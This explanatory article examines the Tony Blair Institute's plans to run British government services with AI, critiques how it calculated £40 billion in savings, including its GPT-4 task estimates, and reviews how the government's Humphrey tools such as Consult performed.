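# The Tony Blair Institute's case for running British government services with AI

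## What does the Tony Blair Institute want AI to do in the British state?

Tony Blair, British prime minister from 1997 to 2007, set up the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change (TBI) after leaving office and is its executive chairman. TBI is a not-for-profit organisation that publishes policy papers and advises governments. The Asian Development Bank (ADB), in *Tony Blair Institute for Global Change*, describes the advice as covering strategy, policy and delivery, with technology a part of all three. TBI's publishing and advising inform each other. For example, its paper on low- and middle-income countries, *Delivering AI Impact*, draws on staff experience inside governments around the world. Since 2023 TBI has argued that Britain should rebuild its public services, and much of its civil service, around artificial intelligence. In the fullest version of the plan, every citizen deals with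 the state through an AI assistant, software decides most routine cases, and ministers test policies in a simulation before adopting them.

British ministers head departments, each covering one field, such as education or transport. Civil servants, who stay when governments change, advise the ministers and run the services. The Treasury controls what departments may spend, and the National Audit Office (NAO) tells Parliament whether they got good value for money. The prime minister's office, known as Number 10, tries to coordinate the rest of government. In *Governing in the Age of AI*, Macon-Cooney, Kakkad and colleagues (2024) argue that nearly all departments do the same three jobs: they deal with citizens, process cases and make decisions. This includes departments as different as the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays benefits to millions of people, and the science department,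 which mostly makes policy. TBI's plan has one AI system for each of the three jobs.

### From industrial policy to the benefits office

TBI's earlier papers were mostly about science and industry. In February 2023 Blair and William Hague, a former leader of the Conservative Party, put their names to a report, *A New National Purpose*. According to Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair and William Hague call for a remade strategic state*, they argued that Britain would decline unless it remade itself as a "strategic state" able to profit from AI, biotechnology and climate technology. A sequel on AI followed in June. When the government published its AI action plan in January 2025, Blair and Hague listed what they had been asking for: much more computing power, investment in "sovereign" AI (capability the country controls), wider access to data, regulation that favours innovation, and reforms to train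 and attract technologists. The list is almost entirely about what Britain should build and whom it should hire, and hardly covers routine administration, such as how a benefits office handles its post.

TBI brought the benefits office into its proposals in the May 2024 report, which it wrote with Faculty, a British company that builds AI systems and has worked for the government. Blair and Faculty's chief executive, Marc Warner, signed the foreword. TBI and Faculty addressed the report to whoever would win the coming election. Most of what people now mean by TBI's plan for the state comes from this report, including the estimate that AI could save up to £40 billion a year.

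### The doom loop

In much of the economy, machines let each worker produce more every year, and wages rise with output. A nurse still treats one patient at a time, but the hospital has to raise pay roughly in line with other employers or lose its nurses, so the same care costs more each year. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and Macon-Cooney and colleagues argue that it leads to a "doom loop" in public services. Because it costs more just to maintain a service, governments put off investment and hold down salaries. Good people then leave or never apply. Macon-Cooney and colleagues report that 37 per cent of the civil service's recruitment campaigns for digital, data and technology staff were failing, and that people with AI skills could earn three to ten times as much in the technology industry. With fewer capable staff, backlogs grow and quality drops. The people who remain come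 under more pressure, more of them quit, and inexperienced replacements slow the service further.

If that is right, the usual remedies of extra money and cuts fall short because they change only the size of a model whose costs keep climbing. AI is supposed to offer an alternative because a service could handle more cases without hiring proportionally more staff.

Later figures fit the story fairly well. *Public-Service Reform in the Age of AI* (Large and Wain, 2026), TBI's next general statement of the case, reports that inputs to British public services rose by almost 25 per cent between 2019 and 2024 while output rose by 14 per cent. Cost disease on its own predicts rising costs, but these figures show services producing less from each unit of input, which is worse. The pandemic and a long shortage of investment are obvious possible explanations for the difference, and TBI's 2024 paper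 mentions the lack of long-term investment. The programme it proposes is also a form of extra spending, on data, software and computing power. TBI's disagreement with people who simply want better-funded services is therefore largely about what the money should buy, and is narrower than the phrase "doom loop" suggests.

TBI expected tools already in use to bring some relief straight away. Its main example was Personal Independence Payment (PIP), a benefit that helps with the extra costs of long-term illness or disability. Claimants waited 15 weeks on average for a decision. Macon-Cooney and colleagues calculated that triage software, which sorts claims by complexity and sends each to the right person, could clear the backlog of new claims in ten months if it raised throughput by 30 per cent, and in three months if it raised it by 90 per cent. Officials would still make every decision. The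 higher figure comes from the National Crime Agency, whose analysts used AI to sort intelligence referrals, a very different task from judging how far an illness limits someone's life. Macon-Cooney and colleagues also use the figure inconsistently. One passage describes a 90 per cent increase in productivity, and another a 90 per cent cut in processing time, which would be a tenfold increase in productivity. The queue has not shrunk since they counted 780,000 outstanding PIP cases; Large and Wain counted 826,609.

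### Three systems for 2030

Better triage leaves the existing departments as they are. The 2030 vision is more ambitious.

Citizens would have a *digital public assistant*, an AI service available by app, website, voice or free public kiosk. It would check in the background the data departments already hold about a person, work out which services that person qualifies for, and mark those as pre-approved. The person would then choose whether to accept them. Simple services would no longer need a form. Portugal already does something like this with a discounted energy tariff. The state links its own data with the energy companies' data, finds the households that qualify and enrols them.

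When the records do not settle the question, the assistant would ask for the missing information in a conversation instead of a form. It would read scanned documents and show a "likelihood of approval" score and an estimated time to a decision. If the case needs a human, the assistant would find a qualified official who is free, transcribe the meeting and advise the official based on the applicant's circumstances. It would also show a single running balance of what the person owes the state and what the state owes them, which no British service did in 2024.

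Macon-Cooney and colleagues compare the approval score to websites that show people their chances of being accepted before they apply for a financial product. The comparison is a little awkward because a lender is free to refuse applicants, while a claimant who meets the rules is entitled to the money and could be put off by a wrongly low score. Macon-Cooney and colleagues object to "ordeals", the forms and delays that hold down demand and fall hardest on people with complicated lives, and a wrong score could become another of these. They also want the assistant to answer to the citizen, not the government, and to share only the minimum of data, with consent. That would take careful institutional design, since the state would provide both the assistant that acts for the claimant and the system that decides the claim.

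Under the report's proposals, officials would get a *Multidisciplinary AI Support Team* (MAST), a software platform connecting many separate tools that departments would build or buy. In 2024 officials largely took cases in order of arrival. MAST would instead assign each official's next task based on expertise, seniority and availability. It would also handle much of the routine work itself, including answering simple freedom-of-information requests, of which departments receive more than 30,000 a year, matching bidders to government contracts, and monitoring those contracts for signs of trouble.

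MAST depends on departments sharing data. To protect privacy, TBI proposes that they answer specific questions about a person instead of sharing full records. Parents, for instance, can get tax-free child care only if they earn above a minimum and below £100,000. The department that holds the income records would confirm, with a yes or a no, whether an applicant falls within those limits, without passing on the salary. The report calls this a "zero-knowledge proof", a term that has a stricter meaning in cryptography. Each access would leave an entry in a log.

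TBI proposes a *National Policy Twin* for ministers and their advisers. A digital twin is a computer model of a real thing, such as a power grid, kept up to date with live data. TBI wants one for policy as a whole, drawing on departmental data, official statistics, forecasts and the text of laws and regulations. An official working on a new policy could ask in plain language about the current situation, then compare hundreds or thousands of options instead of the four or five a team might manage today. The system would rank the options by impact or cost, check for perverse incentives and identify conflicting work already under way in other departments. It would also summarise public consultations and later compare a policy's results with an estimate of what would have happened without it. Because every department, including the Treasury, would start from the same data and assumptions, TBI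 expects fewer arguments about whose numbers are right.

This is the most speculative of the three systems. The nearest precedent in the report is the early-warning system that Faculty built for the National Health Service (NHS) during the Covid-19 pandemic, which forecast patient demand and available beds for all 215 NHS trusts every day. Beds are easy to count, so a forecast of bed use can be checked within days, but the effect of a school reform on earnings is harder to measure and takes much longer to appear. Ranking options also requires somebody to decide how much weight to give each benefit relative to the others.

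All of these systems exist only as designs. The government has built other AI tools, including a suite for civil servants called Humphrey. How well those tools work is a separate question from whether TBI's systems would work.

### One claim, three stages

The plan would hand decisions to software through "earned autonomy", in which a system starts with no power and gains more as it proves accurate. One example is a new claim for housing benefit, which helps people on low incomes with their rent. These claims took about 20 days to process on average in 2024.

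At the start the system is an "AI shadow". Its developers have trained it on past decisions in the same field and on artificial examples. It reads the claim, reaches a decision and writes an explanation, and other models check the decision and explanation for errors and bias. Meanwhile an official decides the claim in the usual way. The official may look at the system's suggestion and accept or correct it, and the corrections become further training material. This stage is meant to test how well the system works, and Macon-Cooney and colleagues expect it to save little time.

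If officials can see the AI's suggestion before they decide, some will follow it, and the two decisions will agree more often than if they had been made independently. A department could avoid this by hiding the suggestion until the official had decided. Training on past decisions has a related problem, because a system that copies officials perfectly also copies their mistakes.

Once the system has proved accurate, it becomes an "AI helper" and proposes the decision on the housing claim. The official reads a summary with the explanation and either approves the decision or flags it for a closer look. Some claims automatically go to full manual review. So does any claim from a person who has opted out of AI-enabled decisions, though with, in the paper's words, "a different standard of waiting times". The large savings begin at this stage because reading a summary takes much less time than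 reading a file.

In the final stage the system is an "AI co-worker" that decides most claims without human review, while officials check a random 10 per cent. Suppose it decides 10,000 housing claims and gets 2 per cent of them wrong. Officials would see about 20 of the 200 bad decisions, and the other 180 would stand unless the claimants complained. The review therefore gives individual claimants rather poor protection, but it gives good warning of general failure, because 1,000 cases are enough to estimate the overall error rate to within about one percentage point either way. It is less useful for detecting problems that affect small groups. If 50 of the claimants share some unusual circumstance, about five of them will be in the sample, which is too few to reveal much. TBI also wants the review to serve as training for new recruits, so some of the reviewers would be the people who know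 the work least.

The report gives no figure for how accurate a system must be before it moves up. Instead, a new unit at the centre of government would write the success measures and test them on 75 critical and heavily used public services.

### What protects the citizen

TBI attaches five conditions to the digital public assistant, under the acronym PEARS. *Predictability* means people should know beforehand what will happen and be able to see the data about them before a service receives it. *Explainability* means people get an immediate reason for every decision, including approvals. *Accountability* means every decision, automated or not, has a named official who answers for it and a quick route for complaints. *Reversibility* means citizens and officials can override the system, and every user can opt out of automated decisions. *Sensitivity* means the system must serve people in unusual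 circumstances as well as it serves the majority.

The named official is probably the most demanding of these. Macon-Cooney and colleagues accept that in some systems no person will take part in each decision, and ask for at least a "human-near-the-loop". At the co-worker stage, the named official would answer for thousands of decisions he or she had never read. Macon-Cooney and colleagues reply that automation frees up the hours officials need to give complaints proper attention. That holds only if the department keeps the officials, and it may not if it counts the freed hours as a saving on salaries.

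Citizens would have the right to opt out, but the Tony Blair Institute acknowledges that they would give up speed in exchange for more control over their data. If the manual queue is much slower, a tenant behind on the rent has little real choice.

### A unit in Number 10

Macon-Cooney and colleagues expected departments to need prompting to do any of this. They wanted the next government, within its first 100 days, to create an "AI Mission Control" in Number 10 under a chief executive reporting to the prime minister. It would absorb two existing central government teams, the Central Digital and Data Office and the Incubator for Artificial Intelligence (i.AI), which builds AI tools in-house. They put equal weight on control of public spending, and wanted the minister who oversees it, the chief secretary to the Treasury, to take charge of digital reform across government, as Australia's finance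 minister does. The Treasury would also direct departments to include AI proposals in their bids for funds.

The report calls for a "Bezos mandate", named after Amazon's founder, which would require every government digital service to give other services documented, secure access to its data and functions. Departments could replace their old computer systems later, so long as those systems could exchange data now. An "only-once principle" would bar departments from asking citizens for information the government already holds. TBI proposed paying AI staff at least 75 per cent of the market rate to recruit people who could build this.

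TBI thinks officials avoid anything that might not work because they fear a critical report from the National Audit Office (NAO), and it asked the NAO to accept a certain rate of failure in some kinds of project. An investor with many small stakes reasons the same way, relying on a few large successes to cover the losses on the rest. This makes good sense for a tool that drafts briefing notes, because a failure does little harm and officials can drop the tool. But when a system that pays people's rent fails, particular tenants bear the losses, and they get nothing from the successes of other projects.

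### How much the machine would decide

Software would decide routine cases, while officials would decide complex ones, using AI to summarise the rules and similar past cases. Ministers would still choose policies, with better forecasts, so "AI-run government" would be too strong a description. Departments would choose and build their own tools and connect them to the shared platforms, rather than all using one giant system.

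The line between routine and complex cases is less clear than that suggests. Macon-Cooney and colleagues include earned-autonomy casework for asylum applications among the things departments could start building immediately. Many asylum claims may well be straightforward in the sense that officials usually agree about them, but a mistake in almost any of them could seriously harm the applicant. The scheme gives a system more autonomy as it proves accurate, and the report does not say whether people should keep making some kinds of decision however accurate the system becomes.

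### What the later papers changed

In July 2024, Blair urged the new Labour government to adopt AI, and TBI published a paper applying the model to the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). TechRadar's *Former PM Blair pushes AI adoption to save UK public sector billions* reported that his proposals aimed to free up £12 billion a year by the end of the parliament. After the election, TBI also published papers applying the model to the NHS and local government.

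In January 2026 Large and Wain combined these ideas into a more radical plan. The 2024 report had promised quick gains "within the existing system", but Large and Wain want to replace that system's foundations. They treat AI as the successor to the ideas that drove earlier reforms: universal provision under Clement Attlee, market discipline under Margaret Thatcher, and choice and competition under Blair. Digital identity, one of several prerequisites in 2024, becomes the base for shared platforms that support services such as health and education. Above those platforms, a layer of live data would show how every service is performing. Ministers would then "signal and steer", setting thresholds and stepping in when the data show a service drifting, and would rely less on central orders and after-the-fact inspections. Budgets would go to whichever tools and interventions worked.

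In a press release for the paper, the Tony Blair Institute (2026) described a welfare platform on which a birth, a rent rise or a lost job would trigger an assessment of what a household is due, "without anyone accessing your data". Predictive software would also identify the households most at risk and offer them help. A program would still have to go through a household's records to make the prediction, even if no official opened a file, and people who dislike the state forecasting their troubles may not be much reassured. The same release repeated the £40 billion estimate from 2024.

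In their 2024 foreword, Blair and Warner said the savings could be achieved with "the technologies and the digital infrastructure we have today". But the Tony Blair Institute's *Reimagined State* now includes a paper called *AI Won't Transform Government Without Governable Data*, which warns that AI built on poor foundations may expose the state's dysfunctions instead of fixing them.

*Leading in the Age of AI*, from September 2026, calls for "a stronger centre driving technological transformation across the state", according to the summary in the Tony Blair Institute's *Shaping policy & debate*. This revives the 2024 idea of a Number 10 unit and is in tension with the January paper, which favoured less command from above and more discretion for front-line staff. The two can fit together if the centre only sets common standards and provides shared platforms, but governments with a strong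 centre do not always limit it to that.

The public mood had changed too. Koopman (2026), in *Tony Blair warns leaders to resist growing AI 'techlash'*, reports that TBI's September papers came out in a fortnight when a researcher left the AI company Anthropic, warning that developers were "gambling with our lives", and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI backed calls to pace the most advanced work. Blair argued that governments could not protect themselves from AI by ignoring it. Harding (2026), in *AI must be at heart of intelligence operations, says Tony Blair*, reports that he also urged governments to use it in more sensitive areas, including intelligence work and policy decisions. But according to Koopman, TBI now wanted a much larger system of independent testing and assurance alongside the overhaul of government. In the 2024 scheme, other models and the department's own officials were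 to do most of the checking of a benefits system.

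## How did the institute calculate billions in savings, and do the figures hold up?

The £40 billion a year that TBI still quotes began as an estimate by the government's Central Digital and Data Office. In autumn 2023 the office looked at how civil servants spend their time, worked out what would happen if AI took over the routine parts, and concluded that AI could automate almost a third of civil service tasks. The analysis was internal, and outsiders know it mainly from a few lines in the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024), which describes it as "indicative". The team had not examined whether the gains were feasible or what they would cost, and according to the National Audit Office it knew the idea needed further scrutiny and a lot of investment.

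### From a third of tasks to £40 billion

Macon-Cooney and colleagues calculated the savings by applying the one-third figure to public-sector staff costs, which they give in a footnote as £176.2 billion in 2022–23, excluding local government. A third of that is a little under £59 billion, and they use £58 billion. They then assume that the gains arrive gradually between 2025 and 2029, adjust for inflation, and reach a total of £199.7 billion over the five years.

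The well-known figure of £40 billion a year is £199.7 billion divided by five, before costs. TBI put the costs at £9.2 billion over the same five years, which leaves about £38 billion a year. The executive summary nevertheless presents £40 billion as the gain "after accounting for upfront and ongoing costs", a small error of about 5 per cent.

The costs hardly affect the estimated savings. Computing power accounts for £4.7 billion, and linking data and building tools for up to £3.75 billion. Most of the rest is salaries for AI staff. TBI thought replacing old computer systems might cost as much as £10 billion over five years. It left this out because those systems already cost £2 billion a year to maintain and replacing them would pay for itself. Including the £10 billion would still leave savings of about £36 billion a year.

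The estimated savings depend almost entirely on how much of the work AI could take over. If it could take over a tenth, the same calculation would give savings of about £10 billion a year after costs. In its report, TBI also mentions an estimate lower than its own, from the Institute for Public Policy Research, another think tank, which valued generative AI in public-sector jobs at £24 billion a year.

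Applying the one-third figure to the whole £176.2 billion is questionable. The figure describes the work of roughly half a million civil servants, but the £176.2 billion also pays for nurses, soldiers and many others whose work is very different. TBI's report also states the figure inconsistently. The auditors reported that almost a third of civil service tasks were routine and open to automation. One chapter of TBI's report gives this as "at least a third of routine tasks", and another as about a third of all tasks. A third of the routine tasks would be much less work, yet TBI attaches the same £58 billion to both.

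People outside government cannot easily check the original source of the one-third figure. In July 2024 someone made a freedom of information request for the National Audit Office's correspondence about it, which the office refused the next month. The office argued in its letter of reply, *NAO report on AI use in government* (2024), that disclosure would make public bodies less willing to give it information in future. The list of tasks that counted as "routine" is therefore still not public.

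### Exposed tasks, saved time and money

Even a perfect estimate of the one-third share would not have given TBI a sum of money, because exposed tasks, saved time and cashable savings are different quantities. An exposed task is one that AI could do or help with. Saved time is the reduction in the hours people spend on such tasks, after counting the time they spend checking the AI's output. A cashable saving is money the employer stops spending, which for staff time nearly always means employing fewer people.

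If 100 caseworkers spend 40 per cent of their week on tasks that AI can help with, and AI halves the time those tasks need, their office gains a fifth of its hours, equivalent to 20 extra people. Its pay bill doesn't change. Each caseworker has about seven spare hours a week, probably a few minutes at a time, which the manager might usefully spend on shortening the queue or reading difficult claims properly. But the office only saves money if it employs fewer people. If it leaves ten posts unfilled as people retire, it saves a tenth of its pay bill rather than a fifth.

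In the May report, TBI converts the share of tasks exposed to AI directly into money. It values a third of the tasks at a third of the wages, as if AI would do them without any human time and the government would stop paying for the time freed. TBI mostly calls the result a "productivity gain", which is defensible, since a shorter queue is a gain even if no staff leave. But Blair and Warner wrote in the foreword that up to £40 billion "can be saved each year", which most readers will take to mean money.

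The same ambiguity affects smaller figures. Macon-Cooney and colleagues report that an automation unit in the DWP, set up in 2017, has saved over 2 million working hours and £54 million. That is about £27 an hour, roughly what an hour of an official's time might cost. The £54 million may therefore just be the value of those hours, which would make it weak evidence that the department spent less.

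### Asking GPT-4 about 19,281 tasks

Seven weeks after the first report, TBI published an estimate that takes these steps one at a time. *The Potential Impact of AI on the Public-Sector Workforce* (2024) starts from O\*NET, an American database that breaks nearly 1,000 occupations down into tasks. TBI said that asking experts about each task would have made the analysis "intractable", so it asked GPT-4, the OpenAI model then behind ChatGPT, which ones AI could do.

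PC Gamer's *The Tony Blair Institute 'did not simply ask ChatGPT for the results'* (2024) quotes much of the procedure. GPT-4 first sorted each of the 19,281 tasks by several features that affect whether AI can do it. TBI had chosen these features after finding that the model did poorly on some sample tasks without guidance. TBI then put the answers into a second prompt, which included an initial verdict on whether AI could probably do the task. Finally, GPT-4 named the type of AI tool needed, estimated the time it would save, and judged whether it would be worth its cost. TBI weighted the results using the Labour Force Survey, an official survey of who does which job in Britain, so that occupations with many public employees counted for more.

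The institute calculated that AI could partly automate more than 40 per cent of public-sector tasks and save about a fifth of all working time. Its definition of AI includes sensors and advanced robots as well as software that writes and summarises. Secretarial and administrative staff were among those with the most to gain, while ambulance staff and probation officers had little to gain.

The public sector's wage bill was £240 billion, so a fifth of it would be £48 billion. TBI left out 2.3 million workers in professions with severe shortages, such as nursing, medicine and some kinds of teaching. It reasoned that they would use the spare time to do less unpaid overtime and give better care. Excluding them reduces the saving to a sixth of the wage bill, or £41 billion a year if the government used AI to the fullest possible extent. Technology, better data systems, training and redundancy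 payments would cost about £4 billion a year in the first parliament and £7 billion a year in the second, then fall back to about £4 billion, leaving a net saving of £37 billion a year in the long run. *The Economic Case for Reimagining the State*, a companion TBI paper, put the net saving at £10 billion a year by the end of the current parliament and £34 billion by the end of the next.

The two calculations produce similar figures, £37 billion and £38 billion, but differ greatly on timing. In the May report, the gains over the first five years come to about £190 billion after costs. In the July paper, TBI estimated that the programme could save a cumulative £15 billion after five years, less than a tenth as much. The May total includes inflation, but that explains only part of the gap. The July estimate assumes a rollout over two parliaments and counts only wages that the government would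 stop paying. The July paper better supports the claim of "£40 billion a year", though savings would reach that level only in the mid-2030s.

The government would make the savings only if it cut jobs. TBI offered it a choice between spending the freed time on better services and "banking" it by cutting the workforce by about a sixth, or around a million people. The companion paper spreads the cuts over a decade, with half a million fewer roles in each parliament. Since the 2.3 million people in shortage professions are exempt, the other 3.6 million or so would lose more than one in four of their jobs. Redundancy payments alone would cost about £24 billion, according to Dunton (2024), in *Blair pushes potential for AI to reduce public sector workforce costs*.

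### The Magic 8 Ball objection

Within two days of publication, the press had noticed that TBI's figures relied on GPT-4. Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, told the technology site 404 Media that TBI might as well have shaken a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that answers questions at random. TBI had prompted GPT-4 in two different ways, but in her view "no amount of remixing will turn it into a sound empirical basis". PC Gamer also covered the story.

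TBI answered that it had built on published research. Its staff had written rules for classifying tasks, tried them on about 200 tasks, and compared the results with expert assessments and experiments on AI at work. Once the results looked credible, they applied the rules to the rest of the database. TBI described this as having "trained a version of ChatGPT", which overstates it, because staff improved the instructions without changing the model. Blair conceded that there was "no definitive precision" in such figures.

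The Tony Blair Institute also offers a more theoretical defence, comparing asking a language model to consulting "the wisdom of the crowd" because the model has learned from text by a vast number of people. Crowds often guess well, but mainly when their members guess separately and their errors cancel out. Much of the text GPT-4 learned from was written before anybody had used a tool like it at work. If that text leaned towards optimism or pessimism, GPT-4's estimates could lean the same way across thousands of tasks, and averaging them would not remove the error.

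TBI's best evidence is a comparison with a 2023 field experiment, in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 758 Boston Consulting Group staff. Staff with access to GPT-4 finished a set of consulting tasks about 25 per cent faster. TBI applied its method to two similar occupations and estimated time savings of 24.7 per cent for management analysts and 19.5 per cent for project management specialists.

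The two close matches are some evidence for the estimates, since random guesses would be unlikely to come that close twice. But two occupations out of nearly 1,000 are a small sample, and both are desk jobs of the kind researchers had already studied, so they are little help in judging the estimates for a prison officer or a school cook. The test was also not properly independent, because TBI had already refined its rules against published studies.

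The experiment and TBI's figures also measure different things. The consultants were faster at tasks chosen for the experiment, while TBI's figures cover whole jobs, including the parts that nobody tested. If tasks like those in the experiment make up half of a management analyst's week, and AI does nothing for the other half, the saving over the week is about 12 per cent. A TBI estimate for the whole job that matched the experimental result would then be too high by a factor of two.

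Bender objects to the source of the numbers, but another problem would remain even if TBI had hired many experts. In *Credible Estimates and Open Science*, a blog post about the affair, Card uses an example from the database, the task of compiling and analysing data for environmental reports and landscaping plans. It is unclear what it would mean for AI to "do" this task, since some software probably helps already, and better software would change the task as well as speed it up. Card doubts that experts could put a reliable number on this either. He also criticises TBI for publishing too little detail for anyone to repeat the exercise, though he credits it with disclosing that it used GPT-4.

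The obvious alternative is to measure by having people do the tasks. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did this in a pilot described in its paper *AI and the future of work*. It gave participants tasks modelled on the same American database in a controlled setting. Testing 19,281 tasks this way would take a very long time, which is why TBI's shortcut was tempting.

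AI has also improved greatly since GPT-4, so the estimate that it could save a fifth of working time may now be too low. TBI allowed for this in one scenario, where AI saves a further 1 per cent of working time each year and the net saving reaches 1.9 per cent of GDP by 2050. Even with better models, though, somebody still has to decide what to do with the time saved.

### A benefits department and a council

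TBI also used its task database to produce estimates for particular organisations, including one that AI could save 40 per cent of staff time at the DWP, twice the public-sector average. An above-average figure is plausible, since the department's staff read many forms and write many letters. But Dunton reported that Blair told BBC radio "you could automate 40% of the tasks there", which is a claim about tasks rather than time. In TBI's results for the whole public sector, using AI for 40 per cent of tasks would save only 20 per cent of staff time.

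For local government, TBI worked with one council and matched its staff's tasks to the database. UKAuthority's *Tony Blair Institute bangs drum for AI in local government* reports that AI could automate or improve at least 26 per cent of the tasks, which TBI equated with a million hours of work a year and a gain of £30 million. TBI scaled this up to £8 billion a year across England and Wales. The hours are again priced at a wage, here £30 each, so the £8 billion is the value of staff time, not a budget cut. The figure also depends on other councils resembling the one that took part, but a rural district that mostly collects bins and decides planning applications has a different workload from a city that runs social care.

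These figures cannot simply be added to the national ones. The July 2024 estimate covers the whole public sector, so it already includes the DWP and the councils. The May estimate leaves out local government, so the £8 billion could in principle be added to it.

### What other estimates add

A 2025 study from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, seems to confirm TBI's case. *Mapping the potential* (Onslow, Poletaev and colleagues, 2025) found that public-sector workers spend about 41 per cent of their time on activities that generative AI could support. Its data suited this purpose better than TBI's. The study used an Office for National Statistics survey of how British public servants spend their time, as Werner (2025) notes in *Report Finds Generative AI Could Support 41% of Public Sector Work*, rather than American job descriptions.

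But the 41 per cent figure measures exposure to AI, so an hour a teacher spends planning a lesson with an AI tool counts as supported whether the tool saves 50 minutes or none. Onslow and colleagues therefore support TBI's first step, that AI is relevant to a large share of public work, but don't test the later ones. Their breakdown also suggests that some of the savings would be hard to turn into cash. The share was highest in education, at 49 per cent, one of the areas where TBI itself expects much of the freed time to go into relieving overworked staff. It was lower for frontline workers than for other staff, at 38 per cent against 46.

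Time-use data also suggest where freed hours might go. The Bennett School of Public Policy (2025) reports that public servants considered 41 per cent of the time they spent on forms too much, and over 18 per cent of the time they spent writing and reviewing reports too little. If AI reduces the time spent on forms, some of the saved time will probably go into reports, and the public may get better decisions at the same cost.

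In January 2025 the government estimated that full digitisation of public services could be worth £45 billion a year, with £36 billion of that coming from the automation of routine tasks. This figure has the same main weakness as TBI's £40 billion, which it is sometimes used to support, because both are estimates of potential savings. It is also broader, because digitisation includes plenty of ordinary software. When Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, appeared with Blair in London in June 2025, he had firmer evidence from a trial of Microsoft's Copilot among 20,000 officials. But the claim Microsoft quotes from him is about time rather than money, that AI tools were "saving civil servants time every day".

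TBI has given two very different estimates of how much of the time saved would become money. In its public-sector paper, the government could turn about five-sixths of that time into cash savings by cutting jobs. In TBI's *The Impact of AI on the Labour Market*, which covers the whole economy, the scenario TBI thought most likely has only a quarter of the time savings leading to job cuts, according to *Blair report on AI's impact on labour markets*, a summary by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. Applying that quarter to the public sector would reduce the £41 billion to about £12 billion a year, before costs. The comparison is rough, because firms whose costs fall can sell more and keep their staff busy, while a finance minister short of money can order departments to shrink. But such an order saves the same wages whether or not the software has freed the time, and if it has not, people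 wait longer for services.

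## What AI tools has the government built, and how well have they worked?

In January 2025 the government announced Humphrey, a set of five AI tools that its in-house team, i.AI, built for civil servants. The tools are much more modest than the systems TBI proposes. They help officials read, search and write, and none of them decides benefit claims. But i.AI and several departments have tested tools of this kind on real work, so TBI's projections can now be compared with some measurements.

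### Redbox, Lex, Parlex and Minute

Redbox was a chatbot that gave officials a secure way to use commercial language models on sensitive documents. The Cabinet Office, the department at the centre of government, had banned ChatGPT. Officials used Redbox to summarise papers, shorten speeches and turn rough notes into sentences, according to *Redbox*, an official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Vallance reported in a written answer to Parliament, *Electronic Government* (2025), that 89 per cent of 282 users in tests seemed to save time. The median saving was two hours a week on the task they used it for most.

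*Building better government*, by the Incubator for AI (i.AI), reports that Redbox had over 6,000 users and 1.3 million messages in total. i.AI closed it in December 2025 because Copilot and similar assistants had become widely available, often through software deals that departments already had. The Department for Business and Trade kept a descendant, DBT Assist, though Dennen and Chernbumroong explain in *From Redbox to DBT Assist* that it was by then a very different product. Redbox's closure is therefore weak evidence that it failed, but it does show how quickly commercial products can overtake a general-purpose tool that a government builds for itself.

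Lex searches British law by meaning as well as by exact wording. It covers 1.5 million sections of legislation, going back to 1267, and 63,000 court cases. It was live by mid-2026, and anyone could connect an AI assistant to it. Parlex searches the parliamentary record, which grows by about 500 pages a day, so officials can quickly find what members have said about a planned bill. i.AI rolled it out to the Cabinet Office and Number 10 in November 2025, and it had over 700 active users by mid-2026. These figures don't measure how often Lex misses a relevant law or how much time Parlex saves.

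Minute transcribes meetings and drafts summaries. i.AI tried it with 400 users in 22 councils in 2025, but its best-known result comes from central government. Vallance said in June 2025 that it had cut the time needed to write up an hour-long meeting there by an hour, and the Incubator for AI's *Transcribing and auto-generating meeting summaries* still describes the full analysis as forthcoming. The local government ministry is now building a version for councils. MHCLG Digital's *Building Local Transcribe for local government* (2026) describes plans to measure how the work currently goes before the trial begins, which would make the results much easier to trust.

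A social worker's notes can affect what happens to a child, so accurate transcription matters a great deal. *Call for stronger governance of AI transcription in social work* (Eichler, 2026) reports on interviews that the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, held with 39 social workers in 17 councils. The interviews covered AI transcription in general, not just Minute. Many of the social workers said it saved them time, but they disagreed widely about how accurate it was.

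### How Consult sorts public opinion

Consult is the Humphrey tool with the most published testing. Before changing a policy, the government usually invites comments from the public. i.AI estimates that central government spends about 75,000 working days and £20 million a year reading them.

Consult first reads all the answers to a question and proposes a list of themes. Officials review the list with some sample answers and ask for themes to be merged, split or renamed. In a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers, they split one theme about "all protected characteristics" into a separate theme for each characteristic. An engineer makes the changes, and they repeat this until everyone is satisfied. A language model then labels each answer with the themes it contains. Officials can check and correct the labels, and a dashboard shows how often each theme came up.

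*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of the tool on that Scottish consultation, which had over 2,000 responses. Six officials divided the answers between them and checked every one. They left Consult's themes unchanged for 60 per cent of the answers, and the average F1 score was 0.76.

Suppose an official finds themes A and C in an answer, and Consult ticks only A. Its precision is 1 because every theme it ticked is right, and its recall is 0.5 because it found only one of the two themes. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 ÷ (1/1 + 1/0.5), or about 0.67. The evaluators calculated this score for each answer and took the average.

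A score of 1 would mean complete agreement with one particular official, and officials often disagree with each other. In an earlier test, two reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose identical themes only 62 per cent of the time, so Consult's 0.76 is quite good by comparison. However, the Scottish officials corrected Consult's ticks, spending a median of 23 seconds on each answer, instead of first labelling the answers themselves. This probably raised the score.

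The corrections moved themes by only about one place in the overall ranking, on average. DSIT's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* (2025) described the results as "nearly identical" to those of officials, which slightly overstates the match. In the question Makinson and colleagues use as an example, Consult found the leading theme in 318 answers and the runner-up in 277. After officials corrected the results, the runner-up led by 329 to 250.

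### The water review

The Independent Water Commission, which reviewed the regulation of water companies in England and Wales, used Consult for a much larger job. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, the tool sorted over 50,000 responses in about two hours, for £240, and experts needed 22 hours to check the results. When two groups of reviewers assessed its work, Consult scored 0.79 against one and 0.82 against the other, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other. The government concluded that the tool was at least as accurate as people.

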